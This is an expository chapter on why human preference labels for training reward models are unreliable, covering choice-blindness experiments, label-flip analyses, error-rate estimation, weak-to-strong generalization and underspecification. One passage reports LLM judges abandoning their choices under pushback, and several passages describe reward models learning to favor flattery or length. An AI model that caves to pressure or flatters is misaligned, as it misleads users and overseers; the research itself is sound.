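The wording of a request can change the label it gets. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, but rated an equally dangerous request in different technical language 0. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content with minor changes of wording. The survey was not a controlled experiment, so that figure is only a rough indication.

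Labels also depend on the form of response people are asked to give. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher numerical rating. Two companies could therefore show the same people the same answers and train reward models that rank those answers differently, because one company asked for comparisons and the other for scores.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when the interface misreports their choice. He recruited 50 paid participants through the website Prolific and had each of them compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In half of the trials, the next page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain the choice. In four trials per person, that answer was the one the participant had rejected.

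Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed (95% interval: 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 noticed none of their four swaps. In one trial, a participant had preferred an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". An earlier experiment with photographs of faces had a similar result, with 87% of swaps undetected.

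The 91% figure doesn't show that the participants never had a real preference. People who choose for good reasons and then trust what the page shows might miss 91% of the swaps, as might people who choose by tossing a coin. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the substitution, and some may have noticed but not objected. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

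The written explanations provide better evidence about the original choices.

| What the explanation contained | Cases out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| A statement that the page showed the wrong answer | 18 |
| Details from the answer originally chosen, but no mention of a swap | 69 |
| Details from the answer shown on the page | 42 |
| Only general praise or criticism | 71 |

In 87 cases (43.5%), the participant's explanation showed some trace of the original choice. Those choices evidently had some basis, even though most of these participants didn't report the swap. The 42 explanations that drew on the substituted answer are harder to interpret, because the page had asked participants to justify the answer in front of them. Language models first sorted the explanations, and Wu then checked the sorting manually.

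The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation software stores the choice when the person clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Testing whether choices are stable would require showing people the same pairs again without deception, which Wu suggests for future work. He did find that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But this compares different people, who may disagree with each other even if each person's choices are stable.

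The experiment shows that explanations written after a choice can be poor evidence of why a person made it. It also suggests that developers shouldn't count on annotators to catch recording errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed until people inspected the data months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. False feedback may also affect later labels, since earlier experiments found that people who were misled about what they had chosen tended to make later choices that matched the false feedback.

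Language models that act as judges can also be swayed. In a separate experiment, Wu asked models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model of the 13 tested gave in 91.4% of the time.

### Telling the faults apart

Repeating a question is the simplest check on a label, but it reveals only some of these faults.

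| Fault | Example | If the same person answers again | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong quantity recorded | Costs used to rank medical need | Same answer | Record something closer to the construct |
| No stable opinion | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Answer varies | Give the label less weight, or allow "no opinion" |
| Different readings of a word | "Helpful" as informative or as supportive | Same answer, though other people differ | Define the word, or ask separate questions |
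| Influence from the interface | An equivalent request rated 0 instead of 100 | Same answer unless the presentation changes | Vary the wording and order, or redesign the screen |

Medical costs would be very consistent on a repeat test, because two clerks adding up the same bills get the same total, but this doesn't show that costs measure what the labels are meant to record. High agreement between annotators doesn't show it either. If nearly everyone prefers to hear that their business plan is good, the labels will agree closely because they record what is pleasant to hear.

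A single label can have several faults at once. A tired annotator with no preference between two answers may pick the one on the left, so the label reflects the layout of the interface instead of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that assigning a response to one takes judgment.

### Could a richer noise model absorb these faults?

Statisticians can add parameters to account for many kinds of error, as in the annotator-specific models in the previous section. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to their position. They accept that such models are available but argue that the categories of response need different treatment, because some responses contain no information about values and others contain information that depends on how someone asked the question.

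The argument is right about some faults if the developers collect suitable data. Suppose annotators pick A over B 70% of the time when A appears first and 40% of the time when it appears second. These rates are 0.847 and −0.405 in log-odds. If position adds a fixed amount when A is first and subtracts the same amount when A is second, the score gap between A and B is the average of the two numbers, 0.221, and the position effect is half their difference, 0.626. Without that effect, annotators would pick A 55.5% of the time. But if the software had always shown A first, the data would contain only the 70% rate, and no statistical model could separate quality from position without a further assumption.

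Asking annotators the same question twice can help estimate how many have no opinion. Suppose some annotators guess at random between A and B, and the rest have an opinion and always give the same answer. If people repeat their earlier choice 80% of the time, 40% of them must be guessing, because guessers match their earlier choice half the time. If 62% of all labels favor A, then 70% of the people with an opinion prefer it, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. With only one label from each person, the same 62% could come from a population with no guessers, in which 62% prefer A.

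Repeated labels don't help if they measure the wrong quantity. A model of medical costs could include a separate adjustment for Black patients, but cost data alone can't determine the size of the adjustment, because lower costs could mean less illness or less treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the discrepancy only because they also had health records. The harm ratings have a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a standard noise model is poorly suited to the more permissive ratings of inconsistent annotators. A model with a separate offset for each annotator could easily represent that pattern, but the developer would still have to decide which annotators were right about harm.

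### Do existing pipelines work well enough?

Another objection is that developers have built useful chatbots from imperfect labels, so the faults can't matter much. Ghafouri and colleagues partly concede this. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and they say the effect of label faults on finished models is still an open question.

Random guessing often does limited damage. In the example with 40% guessers, it shrank the majority for A from 70% to 62% but didn't reverse it, so with enough labels, a developer who needs only the order of the two answers would still get it right. Inattention may have similar effects, and some of the inconsistency in the ratings could be carelessness. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of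 content.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a systematic bias in them. Suppose a critical answer is better than a flattering one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but the flattery adds 0.8 to the second answer's appeal. People will then pick the flattering answer 57% of the time. With a million comparisons, that 57% could be estimated very precisely, and the reward model would still learn to rank the worse answer first.

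Whether a pipeline works well also depends on how its developers evaluate it. The health algorithm predicted costs well, and the GPT-4o update did well in trials with users, but in each case the usual measures had the same fault as the label. Standard accuracy checks may also miss faults in preference labels. In Wu's training experiment, deliberately swapping a tenth of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

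Checking every label fully would be expensive, but a small sample can reveal a good deal. If the company with the two buttons asked 400 users to mark an earlier answer again, and 80% repeated their mark, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 84%, precise enough to show whether unstable opinions were a serious problem. To find out whether users press "helpful" because an answer agrees with them, the company would have to check some of the answers themselves.

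## What does high accuracy against imperfect labels show?

The engineers at the company with the two buttons know that some of the marks are wrong, but they can still measure how well the classifier reproduces the marks, either on the 90,000 it trained on or on the 10,000 they held back. High accuracy on the training marks shows very little, but on the held-out marks it shows that the classifier can predict new marks from the same kind of user. How often the classifier is right about helpfulness still depends on which marks are wrong.

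### Fitting random labels

A model can reproduce its training labels perfectly and learn nothing that applies to new examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated this with CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained ordinary image classifiers with the same settings they had used for the original labels.

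| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on new photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception, an image-recognition design | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Simple fully connected network | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Simple fully connected network | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The likelihood of the training labels is close to its maximum in all four rows, yet accuracy on new photographs ranges from good to no better than guessing. The networks had more than enough parameters to memorize the labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. Inception still fit the random labels when it was trained with a penalty on large weights.

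The experiment rules out one explanation of large networks' success, that they can represent only simple patterns (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). It doesn't show that large networks generalize badly, since the same networks did well with true labels.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, learning the pattern that remained and memorizing the labels that didn't fit it. Their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

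### What held-out labels add

Memorized labels don't help with new examples, so held-out accuracy well above the base rate is evidence that the labels follow a pattern and that the model has learned some of it. Calibration is a separate check. If a classifier is calibrated, users mark "helpful" about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of about 0.8. Engineers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group the predictions by probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of "helpful" labels in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

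A model can be calibrated without being useful. In the citation example, predicting 0.55 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between answers. A reward model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, because doubling all its scores leaves every ranking the same but makes every prediction more extreme.

Calibration is relative to a particular set of labels. *DualEval* fits a statistical model of how 18 language models perform on questions, partly to preference probabilities computed from a reward model's scores. The fitted model's calibration error was 0.01 to 0.03 against those probabilities and 0.07 to 0.16 against the same probabilities rounded to wins and losses. Neither figure measures how well the predictions match human choices.

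A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated to the labels but very poorly calibrated to the construct. In world B, where users trust unsupported citations, the classifier's predictions match the marks exactly, but only 25% of the answers it scores 0.75 are helpful, compared with 75% of those it scores 0.25.

### From 75% of labels to the construct

Take 100 held-out answers. The classifier matches the user's mark on 75 of them, and a careful review finds that the mark is correct on 80. The classifier therefore disagrees with 25 marks, and 20 marks are wrong. With only two possible answers, the classifier is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong mark. If k of the 20 wrong marks are among the 25 it disagrees with, the number of answers it gets right is

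(55 + k) + k = 55 + 2k

The first term is the number of correct marks that the classifier matches, and the second is the number of wrong marks that it contradicts. Since k can be anything from 0 to 20, the classifier could be right about helpfulness anywhere from 55% to 95% of the time.

To narrow this range, we have to assume something about how the two kinds of mismatch are related. If the classifier predicts wrong marks as well as correct ones, the mismatches are independent, so k is 25% of 20, or 5, and the classifier is right 65% of the time. This assumption would be reasonable if users' mistakes followed patterns as regular as those in their correct judgments.

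The estimate is much higher if marks are wrong at random, so that a mark is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the classifier is right about helpfulness. If the classifier's accuracy on helpfulness is c, it matches the marks at a rate of 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c), which equals 0.75 when c = 0.917. Assuming independent errors therefore gives an accuracy of 65% if the classifier's errors are its disagreements with the marks, and 92% if they are its mistakes about helpfulness.

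Higher accuracy on the labels doesn't always raise the best possible accuracy on the construct. The table keeps the labels 80% correct.

| Model matches labels | Lowest possible match with construct | Highest possible match with construct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 55% | 95% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

A model that was always right about helpfulness would match only 80% of these labels. A model that matches more than that must be reproducing some of the labeling mistakes.

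### Labels flipped at random

Random mistakes have a predictable effect on maximum likelihood. Let p be the probability that a user would mark an answer "helpful" if nobody ever pressed the wrong button, and let r be the rate at which marks flip to their opposites. The recorded mark is "helpful" either because the user meant it and it didn't flip, or because the user meant the opposite and it did:

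P(recorded mark is "helpful") = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model fitted to the recorded marks converges to this probability rather than to p. When r is 0.3, an answer with p = 0.9 gets a probability of 0.66, and its log-odds fall from 2.197 to 0.663.

| Probability without flips | Log-odds | Log-odds with 10% flips | Log-odds with 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
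| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.111 | 0.828 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 1.516 | 0.663 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.323 | 0.160 |

The order stays the same as long as r is below 0.5, because r + (1 − 2r)p still rises with p. But the gaps shrink, and large ones shrink proportionally more. With 30% flips, no probability can exceed 0.7, however clear the case. The engineers also need more data. Once flips have reduced a 60% preference to 54%, showing that it is above one half takes about six times as many labels.

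Flipped comparison labels make the Bradley-Terry model misspecified even if it was correct before. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels changes the first two rates to 66% and the third to 69.5%, but under the model, two rates of 66% imply 79% for A over C.

Engineers who know r can solve for p. But they can't get r from the recorded rate alone, because a rate of 66% could come from 30% flips with p = 0.9 or from no flips with p = 0.66.

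### Errors that follow a pattern

Many of the label faults in the previous section depend on what an answer contains, so a model can learn them. For example, an assistant might sound confident in half of its answers and admit some uncertainty in the other half. The confident answers are helpful 60% of the time. Users mark all of the helpful ones "helpful", but also half of the unhelpful ones, so the recorded rate is 80%. The uncertain answers are helpful 80% of the time, but users mark only 70% of the helpful ones "helpful" and none of the unhelpful ones, so the recorded rate is 56%.

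Maximum likelihood converges to 0.80 for confident answers and 0.56 for uncertain ones, which is the wrong order, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated to new marks. Only 22% of these marks are wrong, fewer than in the example with 30% random flips, where the order was preserved. An engineer who knows only the error rate therefore can't tell whether more data will bring the model closer to the construct or make it converge more closely on the wrong ranking.

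### What happened when Wu swapped the labels

Wu tested the effect of random label flips by training reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons between chatbot answers. He swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He used two language models as starting points, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

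DeBERTa's accuracy on the test labels fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Swapping half the labels leaves no information in them, and accuracy then fell by 17.4 points to chance (50%), so accuracy without swaps must have been about 67%. The score gaps shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of the labels halves the average gap for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halves it for Gemma.

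DeBERTa's results fit the derivation well. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. The formula implies that a model fitting the label probabilities exactly would lose half its average gap by the time a quarter of the labels were swapped. Gemma lost half its gap only after a larger share were swapped. One possible reason is that Wu trained each model for a single pass through the data, so Gemma's scores may not have reached their maximum likelihood values.

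The rankings changed more than the accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the unaltered model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

Wu concludes that ordinary accuracy checks would miss such corruption. But his test labels didn't include the added swaps, whereas a company whose annotation tool swapped labels would have the same fault in its held-out data. With 10% of labels swapped in both the training and test sets, measured accuracy would be about 63% instead of 66.5%, and with 30% swapped it would be about 55%. The company might still not notice, because it wouldn't know what accuracy to expect from clean labels.

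Swaps did the most harm when they affected close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. He suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. People are also least consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Experiments that add swaps uniformly may therefore understate the harm from real inconsistency.

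Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. He scored the choices with a "gold" judge, which was the reward model he had trained on the unaltered labels. As he swapped more labels, the improvement over a random choice shrank, and it disappeared when half were swapped. The test measures how far the other models had moved from the judge, and any fault in the original labels would affect the judge as well.

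### How a model can beat its labels

When a model and a label disagree about a yes/no question, one of them is right, so the model is more accurate than its labels if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. This can happen when label errors are random. If the text of an answer determines whether it is helpful, and 30% of labels are flipped at random, a well-fitted classifier predicts a "helpful" label with probability 0.7 for helpful answers and 0.3 for unhelpful ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies every answer correctly, although only 70% of its training labels were correct. Its accuracy against held-out labels with the same error rate would be only 70%. Classifying every answer correctly in this way requires label errors that are unrelated to the content, a model that can represent the true pattern, and enough data that the model doesn't memorize the flipped labels.

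Engineers can also improve the labels by asking several people about each answer and taking the majority's judgment. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five people and 87.4% with seven. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trust the same misleading citation, the majority stays at 70% however many people vote.

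A majority vote also discards information, since votes of 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 produce the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on majority votes with ones trained on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. Under log loss, the best prediction for a soft label of 0.6 is 0.6, while a majority label pulls the prediction toward 1. Soft labels are therefore suited to predicting how people will split.

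*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each labeler's error rates without knowing any true answers. The method typically starts from the majority votes and calculates how often each labeler departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving reliable labelers more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

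Three labelers are enough to show why this can work. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, Ana agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Cal 58%, while Ben and Cal agree 52% of the time. For two labelers with accuracies q₁ and q₂,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The three agreement rates give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (2q − 1)² = 0.64, so her q is 0.9. If Ana then says "helpful" while Ben and Cal say "not helpful", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 to 1 that Ana is right.

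The calculation assumes that each question has one true answer, that each labeler's error rates are the same for every question, and that labelers do better than chance. It depends most on the labelers' errors being independent. If Ben and Cal share a misconception and always give the same answer, the same formula gives an accuracy of 100% for both of them and 58% for Ana, even though Ben and Cal are each still right 60% of the time. The method finds the hidden answers that best explain the labelers' agreement, so those answers include any bias the labelers share.

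### Strong models with weak teachers

Researchers have also studied whether a capable model can do better than a weaker model that labels its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on true labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

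gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students usually outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at the level of the much smaller GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between its teacher and the same large model trained on the true labels. For reward models trained on ChatGPT data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "true" labels for the reward models were human comparisons, so even a student that closed the whole gap would only have matched the large model trained directly on those comparisons.

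Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already represents many of the distinctions that a task requires, so weak labels only have to indicate which one is wanted. They also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. On the language tasks, they tried adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these disagreed with the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

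A student that fits its labels too well loses this advantage. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and recover none of the gap. In reward modeling, students far stronger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before completing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required the true labels.

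A student therefore needs something that stops it from learning the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by the advantage they give the student, which may be greater capacity, a different penalty on complex solutions, or early stopping. It then considers linear regression with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and trains to convergence with no penalty. In this case, the limited number of labeled examples prevents the student from reproducing the teacher exactly.

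How much a student model can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) distinguishes variance, which comes from the particular sample the teacher trained on, from bias, which would remain with a different sample. If the teacher's error is mostly variance, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data and models grow. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's under favorable conditions, but that there is no improvement under others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student that depend on the teacher's accuracy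 and calibration. These results concern simplified models and machine teachers. If human labelers widely prefer flattery, that preference would act more like bias than variance, and a model that represents human judgment well might easily imitate it.

Later experiments recovered far more of the gap on chat preferences. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and recovered 97%. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could have their predictions scored against them as often as they liked, so the labels still guided their choice of method. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another method the researchers tried worked on mathematics but not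 coding.

One of the agents' methods resembles Dawid and Skene's. It fits the weak teacher's error rates by maximum likelihood, lets them vary with features of each example, and uses the strong model's initial preferences as additional evidence about the true label. It recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. When Wen and colleagues applied it to chat data with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to the strong model's initial preferences being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect a better way of eliciting them might help.

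### Reward models beside human labelers

Held-out accuracy is easier to interpret when compared with how often people agree. The figures below come from different datasets, so differences between rows don't measure how much better one labeler or model is than another.

| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| The same people after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% of 75 pairs |
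| Researchers with annotators on HH-RLHF, as cited by Wu | about 63% |
| Two people judging legal answers by a rubric | about 80% |
| DeBERTa with HH-RLHF labels, inferred from Wu's results | about 67% |
| Proprietary reward model with human choices (*DualEval*) | 71.5% to 87.5% |
| Public reward model with human choices (*DualEval*) | 57.3% to 70.8% |
| Best model on personalized preferences | 72.4% to 75.9% |

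The legal figure is from *LegalRewardBench* (2026), in which people checked 5% of the 1,331 pairs, or about 67. The three-day figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%.

A model can match human labels more often than people agree with each other. If people choose one answer over another 80% of the time on every pair, two independent choices agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the more common choice is right 80% of the time. If people instead always agree on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement is still 68%, but no model can be right more than 68% of the time. So when agreement is 68%, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 68% and 80%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. DeBERTa can therefore match the HH-RLHF labels slightly more often than the researchers did without being a better judge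 of quality.

A model may also fall short because it lacks information. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's criteria with one written to ignore them. Human raters gave the matching answers average scores of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the others about 1.5, so the labels are clear to anyone who knows what the user wants. The reward models in the main test didn't see the user's profile. The best of them, Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% in the three subject areas.

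The proprietary model in *DualEval* scored 74.2% on everyday prompts, although its developers had trained it on more than five million human comparisons. That is close to Gemini-3-Flash's result, but the cause may be different, since people may disagree about those answers. Collecting a second independent choice on the same pairs would show how much room there could be for improvement. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that ten models given only the text scored below 0.74 on HH-RLHF, on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. Adding each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. The text-only models had therefore not reached the limit set by disagreement in the labels, although part of what the better models learned may be annotators' preference for answers of a certain length.

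## Why can models that fit equally well have learned different things?

Two models can give the same probability to every mark in a log and still predict differently on new answers when they rely on different features that always occur together in the log. Suppose the company with the two buttons has a log containing only long, helpful answers and short, unhelpful ones. Users press "helpful" on 90% of the helpful answers and 10% of the unhelpful ones. One classifier has learned to recognize helpfulness, and another only counts words.

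| Kind of answer | Share of the log | Helpfulness rule predicts | Length rule predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and long | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unhelpful and short | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Helpful and short | 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unhelpful and long | 0% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both classifiers have an average loss of 0.325 nats and match 90% of the marks. A held-out set can't distinguish them, because a random sample of this log contains only long helpful answers and short unhelpful ones. The engineers need short helpful answers or long unhelpful ones. If a user marks a short helpful answer "helpful", that mark is nine times as probable under the helpfulness rule as under the length rule. Two such marks make the ratio 81 to 1.

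D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Here, users' marks are a good guide to helpfulness, but the log lacks the answers that would separate the two rules. In worlds A and B, by contrast, you couldn't tell from the marks which answers helped people. An oracle that predicted every button press would get all four kinds of answer right, so underspecification is a weakness in the step from model to label, and labels on the missing answers can fix it.

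Real logs usually contain a few exceptions, which are short, helpful answers or long, unhelpful ones. If these make up 1% of the answers, the length rule matches 89.2% of the marks and the helpfulness rule still matches 90%. An engineer who saw only the 89.2% would have no reason to suspect a problem. But on the 100 exceptions in a held-out set of 10,000 answers, the length rule would match only about 10 marks.

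### How training chooses between equal fits

When many models fit equally well, the training procedure determines which one is returned. Suppose a logistic classifier has one input for signs in the text that an answer is helpful and another for length, each coded 0 or 1. Any two weights that add up to 4.394 fit the log equally well. Gradient descent from zero gives both weights the same updates, so each ends at 2.197. The classifier then gives a short helpful answer log-odds of 0, halfway between −2.197 and 2.197, which is a probability of 0.50.

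Small changes to the training procedure lead to different weights and predictions but exactly the same loss.

| Training procedure | Helpfulness weight | Length weight | Prediction for a short, helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent from zero | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.50 |
| The same, with length coded 0 or 2 | 0.879 | 1.758 | 0.21 |
| Adam from zero, with length coded 0 or 2 | 1.465 | 1.465 | 0.32 |
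| Gradient descent, with the helpfulness weight starting at 2 | 3.197 | 1.197 | 0.73 |

Doubling the number that encodes length doubles the gradient of the length weight, so the classifier relies more on length. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels the difference in step size. The last row is a crude model of pretraining. If a network already responds to helpfulness before it sees any marks, gradient descent preserves that initial response, because no example in the log contradicts it.

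The architecture also affects which rule a model learns. A network that averages its representation over all the words in an answer can't easily count them, so it is less likely to learn a rule based on length. A learning procedure's inductive biases are the properties that lead it to one model rather than another that fits equally well.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that no single bias suits every task. Photographs of birds usually show nature in the background and photographs of cars usually show streets, so a classifier can label them by the object's shape or by the background. People normally want it to use shape, but for traffic signs or medical scans it may be better to prioritize color or texture. The classifier can't learn from the photographs alone which feature its developers want it to use.

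Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes. The numerator is the volume of the largest set of models that all have low training and validation loss but nearly always disagree with one another on data from outside the training distribution. The denominator is the volume of all models the architecture can represent. To find such models, they train several at once on the same data and penalize any two for responding to the same small changes in the input. When they applied this method to answering questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image.

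### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues showed early on how common underspecification is, with examples from epidemiology, genetics, medical imaging and language. Their epidemic example has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

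For neural networks, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict how it ranked on pixelated ones.

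They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions came from five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned 20 times. Every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each version rate how similar sentences such as "a doctor is walking" were to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. A version that used no gender stereotypes would give both pairs the same rating. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at only 0.3 in some versions, but at 0.7 in others. Again, performance on the ordinary task did little to predict how much a version relied on gender.

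D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where a shortcut does improve predictions. One skin cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the picture, so the best predictor for those photographs has to use it, and retraining with another seed wouldn't help. Likewise, if annotators choose longer answers even when shorter ones are just as good, the fault is in the labels, and any model that predicts them well will use length. If annotators don't care about length but rarely see a short answer that is better, models may differ in whether they learn to favor length. Comparing models trained with different seeds helps distinguish the two situations, although models trained in the same way can also share a shortcut that the labels don't require.

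### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a similar experiment on reward models. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on human comparisons. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. On average, the largest models matched 71.4% of human choices between summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% of choices between an assistant's answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

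The researchers then had a language model write several new outputs for each prompt and checked how often two reward models gave the same output the highest score. The figures are for the largest models.

| Task | Outputs to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Summaries | 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6% |
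| Assistant's answers | 2 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 50% |
| Assistant's answers | 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6% |

Two models can easily pick different outputs out of 16, because several may be almost equally good. Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on familiar data, since two models that each match 71% of the labels could differ on as many as 58% of the pairs. But pretraining clearly has an effect, because models from different pretraining runs agreed less often than models from the same run, although the runs differed only in their seed and the models had learned from the same comparisons.

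Developers can train several reward models and average their scores. The scores must be on comparable levels, but training on comparisons leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this constant by adding a small penalty that pulled the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero. They used individual models and averages of five to pick the best of 64 summaries from a language model. They then compared each pick with a summary from the same language model without selection, using a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time for individual models, 87.3% for averages of five models from one pretraining run, and 90.0% for averages of five from different runs.

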